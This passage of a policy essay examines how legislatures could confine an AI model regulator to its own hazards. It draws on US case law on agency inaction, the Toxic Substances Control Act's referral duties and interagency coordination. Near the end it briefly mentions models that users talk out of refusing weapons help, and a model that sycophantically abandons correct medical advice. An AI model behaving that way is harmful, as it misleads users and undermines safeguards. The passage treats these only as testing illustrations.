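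In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which later led to the dispute over permits, the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the agency. The EPA had relied on the tobacco decision to argue that the Act did not cover greenhouse gases, but the majority replied that limiting emissions would not ban cars. The EPA had also argued that fuel economy was the Department of Transportation's responsibility. The majority accepted that the two agencies' duties might overlap, but did not think this excused the EPA from its own.

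The Court rejected the EPA's policy reasons because they had nothing to do with the question Congress had asked, which was whether the gases contribute to dangerous pollution. The agency could answer no or explain why it could not reasonably form a judgement, but disliking the consequences of a yes was not a valid reason to decline. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the Act set no deadline for the judgement, so the EPA was free to postpone it for ordinary practical reasons.

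*Chaney* did not protect the EPA because that case concerned enforcement, and the petitioners wanted a rule. The majority reasoned that agencies refuse to write rules less often than they refuse to pursue violations. Refusals to write rules also more often involve questions of law, and agencies must explain them publicly. Courts may therefore review them, though very deferentially.

The EPA's defeat led to few similar victories. In 1977 the FDA proposed withdrawing its approval of penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed, but it never held the necessary hearings. In 2014 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that the FDA did not have to hold them and could reject two petitions asking it to. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented, relying on *Massachusetts v. EPA*. He objected that the court was letting the FDA call a drug unsafe and then refuse to withdraw its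 approval.

### Which refusals courts will correct

A court is most likely to correct a refusal if Congress has specified both the event that triggers a duty and the action the agency must then take, as the import law in *Cook* did. A broad duty to protect the public is usually not enough. One statute required the Bureau of Land Management to keep certain land fit for designation as wilderness, and campaigners sued to make the Bureau do more about off-road vehicles there. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that judges can compel only a specific action that the law requires, and that a general duty to look after land left too much to the Bureau's choice. If a law told a model agency only to "keep AI safe", the family of the man with chest pain would likewise be unable to compel it to act.

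Since 2024, American judges have had to decide whether an agency has jurisdiction without deferring to its reading of an ambiguous statute, but they usually let the agency decide whether it has enough staff. This gives officials an incentive to cite other priorities when they decline, as the FAA did, even if their real objection is that the subject is outside their jurisdiction. Legislators then learn less about where the gap is.

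The person suing must also have an injury that the court will recognize. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the state owned coastline that rising seas were eroding, and the majority gave weight to its position as a state. EPIC could not show a comparable injury. A borrower who never learns that a chatbot misled her about a loan is in an even weaker position to sue.

If the dead man's family asks the FDA to act against the chatbot's developer, *Chaney* would almost certainly protect a refusal. If they ask instead for a rule on when a chatbot counts as a medical device, the FDA must give reasons for refusing, and a court can review them. But the FDA could reply that it is still studying generative AI, and most judges would probably accept that for some years. The family might also have to show that the chatbot is likely to harm them in future, so a claim for damages against the developer may be more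 useful.

British courts start out less forgiving of an agency that declines to act. In *Padfield*, the 1968 case on the purposes of statutory powers, dairy farmers in south-east England thought the official milk scheme paid them too little, and the minister refused to send their complaint to the committee set up for such disputes. The House of Lords held that he could not use his discretion to frustrate the Act, and ordered him to consider the complaint properly. He then referred it to the committee, which supported the farmers, but he did not carry out its recommendation. American law has a similar limit. *Massachusetts v. EPA* required the EPA to give a lawful answer but did not itself require any rule on cars.

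### When declining is right

An agency should often decline. The harm may be too small to justify regulating, as the FDA reasonably concluded about the glowing fish, or the agency's only remedy may be worse than the harm.

The most common justification for declining is that another body would do the work better. The argument is convincing if that body has the necessary power and intends to use it. The FDA met both conditions when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission left it the approval of radioactive drugs. A model agency staffed by security specialists would also be right to leave a chatbot's advice about chest pain to a medical regulator that was already examining the chatbot. The argument is much weaker if the medical regulator has already declined.

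Lack of expertise is a weaker reason for declining a subject than it sounds, because an agency that declines never needs to learn about it. The EPA had to build up much of its knowledge of pollution after Congress gave it the task. A better test is whether any other agency knows more. The FAA could fairly say that many people outside aviation knew more about drone privacy, although none of them ran a federal agency with general power over the subject. The FDA cannot easily say that others know more about a chatbot's advice on chest pain, because it employs doctors and has already worked out how to test whether software recognises an emergency.

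An agency that declines to act can also do harm by keeping others out. The FEC's chairman told the FCC that political advertising belonged exclusively to the FEC, which then wrote no rule. The FAA's decision, by contrast, left states free to pass privacy laws, and the FDA's decision on the GloFish did not stop California from keeping the fish off sale until 2015. An agency that claims exclusive jurisdiction and then does nothing leaves the public worse off than one that admits it has no power, because it discourages other agencies that might have acted.

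## How could a model regulator keep to its own task?

A legislature that creates an agency to regulate AI models can write rules that keep the agency out of medicine, finance and elections, and others that ensure someone else oversees those fields. American law already contains rules of most of these kinds. They have been tested longest in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which lets the EPA control industrial chemicals and specifies when it should pass a risk to another agency.

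### Naming the hazards

A mandate limited to listed hazards makes everything else legally irrelevant to the agency's decision. American nuclear law divides authority over power stations in this way. The federal government alone regulates their radiation hazards, and since 1959 the Atomic Energy Act has preserved the states' power to regulate them for other purposes. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because California justified it on economic grounds, arguing that plants with nowhere to send their waste might become too expensive to run. California would have lost if it had given radiation safety as its reason.

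The case also shows that this rule is weak, since a lawyer can usually supply an acceptable purpose. A model regulator that wanted medical test results could argue that a model good at diagnosis might also help someone design a disease.

A closed list of hazards also goes out of date. American drug law partly solves this by letting officials ban a newly identified drug for two years while they decide whether to control it permanently. An AI regulator could have a similar power to add a hazard temporarily, with the addition lapsing unless the legislature confirmed it in a public vote.

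### A licence on top of sector approval

Some proposals would license uses as well as models while leaving the sector regulators in place. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a campaign group concerned with human extinction, proposes three licences. A developer would need one to use more than 10^25 operations to train a model, and a data centre would need another to run more than 10^17 operations a second. The third would cover applications, so the health company would have to declare the purpose and sector of its symptom checker, and would still need the medical regulator's approval. A footnote gives a sensible reason for this, which is that a company could otherwise build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use of it.

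The declarations would be useful in themselves, because nobody now has a register of which sectors rely on which model. But the regulator could also refuse a licence. It would oversee applications that present "catastrophic or extinction level risks", and it would also license developers to ensure that models "do not pose risks to the American public". Bad advice about chest pain is a risk to the public, so the licensing duty would undo the limit that the first duty sets on the regulator's task.

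*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by five student fellows at Dartmouth College (Verma, Salha and colleagues), proposes licensing deployment but leaving research and development free. A new agency would certify AI systems before release, with a review board drawn from engineering, medicine, law, ethics and other fields. This spares researchers, but all of the agency's work would then concern how AI is used. In medicine, it would have a few doctors on a board, while the medical regulator would have a staff of them.

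Coglianese and Crum help explain why one licence for every use would be hard to write. They find that each of the usual kinds of rule has limits when a technology has many functions. A prescriptive rule tells companies what steps to take, which works if their products are alike. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method to the company, but the regulator must be able to measure the result, and a good result for a loan adviser has little in common with one for a symptom checker. Disclosure helps only people who can use the information, and liability applies only after someone has been harmed.

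They see more promise in management-based regulation, in which a company must study its product's risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow it, while the regulator inspects the plan and the company's record of following it. Food factories already work under such rules. The method suits general-purpose models because the developer does not have to wait for officials to foresee each danger. But it can also unintentionally widen a regulator's mandate. If the law requires a plan for "all reasonably foreseeable risks", the inspector has to judge whether the plan's pages on heart attacks are good enough. A model agency could avoid that by inspecting only the parts of the plan that deal with its own hazards and leaving deployers' plans to the regulators of their fields.

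### Saying what a decision does not decide

A law can state expressly what courts and other agencies may not read into a regulator's decision. The Toxic Substances Control Act needed such a statement because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers under a statute that does not apply to working conditions over which another federal agency exercises its own power to regulate workplace safety. The EPA might therefore have displaced OSHA each time it restricted a chemical in factories. Section 9(c) of the Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Relationship to other Federal laws* (2022), prevents this by providing that the EPA shall not "be deemed to be exercising" that kind of power.

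An AI statute could similarly provide that permission to release a model does not mean the regulator has found it fit for medicine, lending or elections. Judges would follow this provision, but the symptom checker's customers would never see it. Under American device law, a company commits an offence if it suggests to customers that a device has official approval when the device reached the market by the shorter path, as equivalent to an older product. The same rule for AI would stop the health company from advertising a "government-approved model", but journalists and members of parliament could still conclude that the model had government approval.

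A savings clause keeps a new law from displacing other laws. In the U.S. Code, *Application of other laws* makes the wool labelling law "in addition to, and not in substitution for" other Acts. The clause for lead, *Relationship to other Federal law*, is conditional. It lets other federal agencies keep their powers over lead if their requirements are "at least as stringent". That condition makes sense for lead because everyone measures it in the same units. In a law on AI models, it would cause lengthy disputes, because a court might have to decide whether a medical regulator's rule on chest pain was as stringent as a model agency's rule on cyberattacks.

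Even a clear savings clause can fail to protect lawsuits. In 1992 Alexis Geier was badly injured when she drove a 1987 Honda into a tree, and she sued Honda because the car had no driver's side airbag. The federal car safety statute has a savings clause, under which complying with a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled against her in 2000, by five votes to four. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the majority thought a jury verdict requiring airbags would undo that choice.

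A developer could make the same argument if a model agency had let it choose among safeguards. The drafters could reduce this risk by limiting the agency's choices to the listed hazards, so that a choice between two defences against hackers would have no bearing on a lawsuit about a heart attack.

### How section 9 works

None of these rules obliges anyone to deal with chest pain. For that a legislature needs a referral duty, which obliges an agency to pass a problem to the body responsible and obliges that body to answer. Section 9(a) of the Toxic Substances Control Act works in five steps:

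1. The EPA finds that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk and decides, at its own discretion, that a law administered by another agency could reduce the risk enough.
2. It sends that agency a report on the risk, the activity that causes it and the evidence, and publishes the report.
3. The other agency must determine whether its law can deal with the risk and, if so, whether the activity really presents it. The EPA sets the deadline, which may not be shorter than 90 days. The agency publishes its answer with reasons.
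4. If the agency declares that the risk does not exist, or answers on time and starts to act within 90 days of publishing its answer, the EPA may not regulate that risk under its main powers in the Act.
5. If the agency does neither, the EPA must act itself. Congress added this step in 2016.

The fourth step keeps the EPA out of a field that a competent agency has taken up, and the fifth keeps both agencies from neglecting the risk. But the other agency only has to begin writing a rule within 90 days. It can then take ten years to finish, and the EPA must stay out the whole time.

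### Four referrals in eighteen years

GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act*, a review by Congress's auditors, counted four formal referrals from the EPA to other agencies up to 1994. The EPA referred two chemicals, methylenedianiline (MDA) and butadiene, to OSHA in 1985, followed by a group of solvents called glycol ethers in 1986. In 1990 it referred dioxin in bleached paper food wrapping to the FDA.

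OSHA met every deadline for answering the EPA's referrals, but it had no deadline for deciding whether to regulate. The EPA announced the MDA referral on 5 July 1985, chiefly because of the risk of cancer, and OSHA replied the following February in *Methylenedianiline, 4,4'-* (1986). OSHA's *4,4'-Methylenedianiline (MDA)* (1989) then proposed to limit workers' exposure to an average of 10 parts per billion over eight hours, and its *Occupational Exposure to 4,4' Methylenedianiline (MDA)* (1992) set the final standards, more than seven years after the referral. On butadiene, OSHA agreed in April 1986, the month its answer was due, that workers were at risk, and it issued a final standard in 1996. It proposed limits for glycol ethers in 1993 and withdrew them ten years later.

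EPA officials gave GAO two reasons why formal referral had not been very effective. The first was that the two agencies had to meet different legal tests. The EPA had to show an "unreasonable" risk by weighing the harm against the cost of control, a test that had no meaning under OSHA's statute. OSHA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1986), an agreement with the EPA on how to run section 9, describes the difference. OSHA had to prove a "significant" risk to employees and show that an industry could afford the remedy and had the technology for it, so it had to build much of the case again. The second reason was that the EPA could not easily change the plans of an agency with its own priorities.

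If the model agency reports that a model is "unacceptably sycophantic", a medical regulator can do little with that conclusion, because the law requires it to judge whether a device is safe for its intended use. The regulator could use the test questions, the model's answers and the number of times the model changed its advice.

Agencies also referred problems informally. The EPA notified OSHA of concerns about four more chemicals without finding an unreasonable risk, so OSHA had no duty to reply. GAO counted another 16 cases in which EPA officials simply told other agencies about their concerns.

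An agency can also use a referral to avoid regulating a subject. In February 1985 the EPA announced that it would stop trying to regulate asbestos and refer the matter to OSHA. Members of Congress and environmental groups accused the EPA and the White House budget office of subverting the process, and the EPA suspended the referral a month later. It issued its own asbestos rule in 1989, and a court overturned most of that rule in 1991.

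The underlying disagreement was about the purpose of the whole Act. The EPA mostly read it as a law for filling gaps left by other laws, while some in Congress saw it as covering all chemical risks. By 1994 the EPA had used the Act to control nine of the more than 72,000 chemicals on its list. The demanding standard of proof explains much of that record, so section 9 was not the only cause. Still, the EPA had stayed out of neighbouring agencies' fields while those agencies, according to GAO, were slow to deal with toxic chemicals themselves.

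### After the 2016 amendment

The new fifth step gave a referral a consequence, but the EPA has to make one only if it decides that the other agency's law would be enough, so it can avoid a referral by deciding otherwise. In 2024 the EPA limited workers' exposure to methylene chloride, a solvent, to 2 parts per million, while OSHA's limit was 25. Bloomberg Government's *Debate Swirls Over Agency Oversight of Workplace Chemical Safety* reports industry's argument that the EPA should have asked OSHA first, and the unions' reply that the statute leaves this to the EPA. A court filing by the American Chemistry Council (2026) describes the same complaint in a challenge to the EPA's 2024 rule on asbestos.

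Halprin (2023), in *Methylene Chloride Proposal*, a paper for the business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation, predicted that the EPA would largely replace OSHA in setting limits on toxic chemicals at work. That has not happened yet. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, explains that a federal appeals court cancelled the methylene chloride rule on 15 September 2026 because it found the EPA's evidence and methods inadequate. The EPA has also erred by doing too little. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, reported that the agency had once left workers out of its study of the same solvent, apparently because it assumed OSHA was protecting them. A former OSHA official testified that OSHA's powers were too limited to do so.

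Congress has since told the EPA to revise its latest agreement with OSHA to "meaningfully delineate" their roles, according to the law firm Sidley's *Congress Signals Changes to EPA-OSHA Coordination for Chemical Safety Regulation*. The EPA has again found that butadiene endangers workers, and JD Supra's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene* raises the possibility of a "novel" referral to OSHA, although the EPA made the same referral in 1985.

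### Agencies that share a field

Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that merging the agencies, instead of making them write to each other, would not solve the problem. Legislatures constantly give related work to several agencies. Jotwell's review of the article notes that fifteen federal agencies have a part in food safety, and that salmon belong to one department in fresh water and another in salt water. The EPA's history supports Freeman and Rossi's argument. GAO found that even within that one agency, when the chemicals office passed a risk to another office, the Act did not require that office to report what it meant to do. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, treats the choice between combining decisions and dividing them as a permanent problem.

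Freeman and Rossi recommend several tools instead. A statute can require one agency to consult another, as section 9 does. Agencies can also sign formal agreements, as the EPA and OSHA did in 1986, or make policy jointly. In 2010 the EPA and the Department of Transportation issued a single set of rules for new cars that limited greenhouse gases under one statute and set fuel economy standards under another. A manufacturer could satisfy both with the same cars. The two goals were compatible because a car that burns less fuel emits less carbon dioxide, but the partnership still depended on political agreement, and the agencies later went back to issuing separate rules.

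Joint review of a general-purpose model would have to include regulators from every sector, and the slowest of them would determine when the model could be released. Testing whether the model can help with weapons would be delayed while officials argued about its use in lending. Joint review suits products that combine two hazards, such as a model without biological safeguards for a hospital's virus laboratory.

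Sharing evidence requires much less of the agencies involved. Since 2016, section 9(e) has required the EPA to pass on information about exposure to a chemical if another agency could reduce that exposure under a law it administers. The EPA does not have to find an unreasonable risk first, and the receiving agency does not have to reply. The FDA's proposed master file would do something similar for models used in medical devices. Sharing does not help when confidentiality rules block the transfer or the receiving agency has no power to act. A model regulator should also send its results without a pass mark, or everyone else will treat its view of a good score as the standard.

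### Delay and paperwork

The 1986 agreement between the EPA and OSHA supports the view that coordination produces only meetings. Under it, the EPA would send OSHA a list of chemicals twice a year, by 30 April and 31 October. OSHA would acknowledge the list within 30 days, and staff would meet on the first Wednesday of the following month. Both agencies agreed that neither the list nor the acknowledgement decided anything. By 1994 the arrangement had led to at most one more formal referral to OSHA.

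The fault in that duty was that it required only contact, whereas American law on endangered species requires a result. A federal agency whose project may harm a protected species must consult a wildlife agency, usually the Fish and Wildlife Service, which normally has 90 days for a formal consultation and 45 more to write its opinion. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li examined 88,290 of the Service's consultations between 2008 and 2015. The typical one took far less time than the law allows, and most were informal exchanges that ended quickly. None stopped a project because of a finding that it would endanger a species' survival, but the consultations may still have had an effect, because agencies may change their plans during the talks or avoid proposing the worst projects.

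*NEPA, the ESA, and the Tradeoffs of Interagency Coordination* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2020) compares this law with the one on environmental impact statements and recommends judging coordination separately for each function. For AI, that suggests sharing test results freely while leaving each decision with one agency. *Congress's Agency Coordination* (Shah, 2018) makes a different objection, that laws forcing agencies to coordinate can make it unclear who answers to the president. Published replies partly address this, because anyone can read which agency accepted a problem and which refused.

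A rule requiring the model agency to refer evidence to sector regulators could be short. The sector regulator would have 30 days to accept the referral or decline it with reasons, and accepting would start a deadline for a decision. Rushing would make some decisions worse, so the regulator should be free to decide only on a temporary warning by the deadline while it studies the rest of the case.

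### Somebody to catch the rest

A rule that requires a regulator to refer risks to other agencies also needs to settle who handles a risk if those agencies don't act. Under Section 9 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the risk returns to the EPA, which knows chemicals well but then has to regulate workplaces. If neglected medical risks returned to the model agency in the same way, it would become a medical regulator because other agencies had failed to act.

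The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 gives a separate body, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, power over products that people use at home, at school or for recreation, except for a list of products that other agencies regulate, such as cars, food, drugs and medical devices. The Commission therefore did not need a new law to deal with hoverboards. A default agency for AI would likewise be responsible for any harm to the public that no sector regulator had accepted. Because everyone would know in advance which agency was responsible, it could not share the blame for doing nothing, as the three agencies in the earlier calculation could.

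The Federal Trade Commission is the obvious American candidate for a default agency, since it already acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, including those that involve AI. However, it has no power over banks or government offices, so the loan adviser and the voter assistant would fall outside its authority unless Congress changed the law. Any default agency would also get the awkward cases, in fields where it had no specialists, and sector regulators would find it easier to decline cases. A legislature could require a regulator that declines a case to lend its experts for it. It should also deny the default agency any power to block a model's release, or the country will have two agencies regulating models.

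### Three mandates for three products

Suppose the country in the running example gives its medical regulator power over products sold for a medical purpose, its banking supervisor power over banks, and its electoral authority power over parties and campaign money. Its consumer agency is the default under the third mandate and can order companies and public bodies to warn people or correct a service.

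| Product | Who must act | Who may decline | What is still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"The model must be safe"** | | | |
| Symptom checker | The model agency, which must decide how many missed heart attacks are tolerable; the medical regulator, for the product | Nobody in law, though the medical regulator may lean on the approval | Faults that the health company's instructions add |
| Loan adviser | The model agency; the banking supervisor, for the bank | Nobody in law, though the supervisor may lean on the approval | Unfair prices that appear only in the bank's records |
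| Voter assistant | The model agency | The electoral authority | Deadlines that change after release |
| **"No serious help to cyberattacks or weapons"** | | | |
| Symptom checker | The medical regulator | The model agency | The same advice from a general chatbot |
| Loan adviser | The banking supervisor | The model agency | Loan advice from a chatbot with no bank behind it |
| Voter assistant | Nobody outside the election office | The model agency and the electoral authority | The wrong deadline, unless the office notices |
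| **The same, with a referral duty and a default agency** | | | |
| Symptom checker | The medical regulator; the consumer agency, for a general chatbot | The medical regulator, for the chatbot, with published reasons | Injuries before the answer arrives |
| Loan adviser | The banking supervisor; the consumer agency, for a general chatbot | The supervisor, for the chatbot, with published reasons | Losses that leave no complaint |
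| Voter assistant | The consumer agency | The electoral authority, with published reasons | Voters who miss the deadline before anyone reports it |

The first mandate gives the model agency the most work but still misses faults that arise after release. It also gives the agency a reason to refuse a good model because of one bad use. The second mandate keeps the agency entirely to its own task, but it doesn't help the man who asked a general chatbot about his chest pain.

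Under the third, suppose the agency's staff are checking whether users can talk a model out of refusing to help with weapons, and they notice that it also abandons correct answers when a user sounds hopeful. They must send the test and its results to the other regulators. The medical regulator accepts the symptom checker but declines the general chatbot because it makes no medical claim. The consumer agency then has to take the chatbot, and can order the developer to show an emergency number whenever someone mentions chest pain. If the staff had noticed nothing, a complaint could still start the process, provided that any agency that received one had to forward it.

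Retraining the model would repair a fault thoroughly, but no agency in this arrangement can order the developer to do it. A legislature could let the consumer agency order a repair when two sector regulators have each confirmed the same fault in their own field. The people who understand medicine and lending would then make the findings, and the order would go to the developer, the only company able to act on them. Developers would reasonably object that a repair for patients might make the model worse for novelists, so the agency would have to let them choose the method.

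Some harms would produce neither a test result nor a complaint. The banking supervisor would have to look for the loan adviser's unfair prices in the bank's records. The consumer agency could discover bad loan advice from a general chatbot only by giving it profiles of invented borrowers from different districts, much as the Dutch data protection authority gave chatbots profiles of invented voters.
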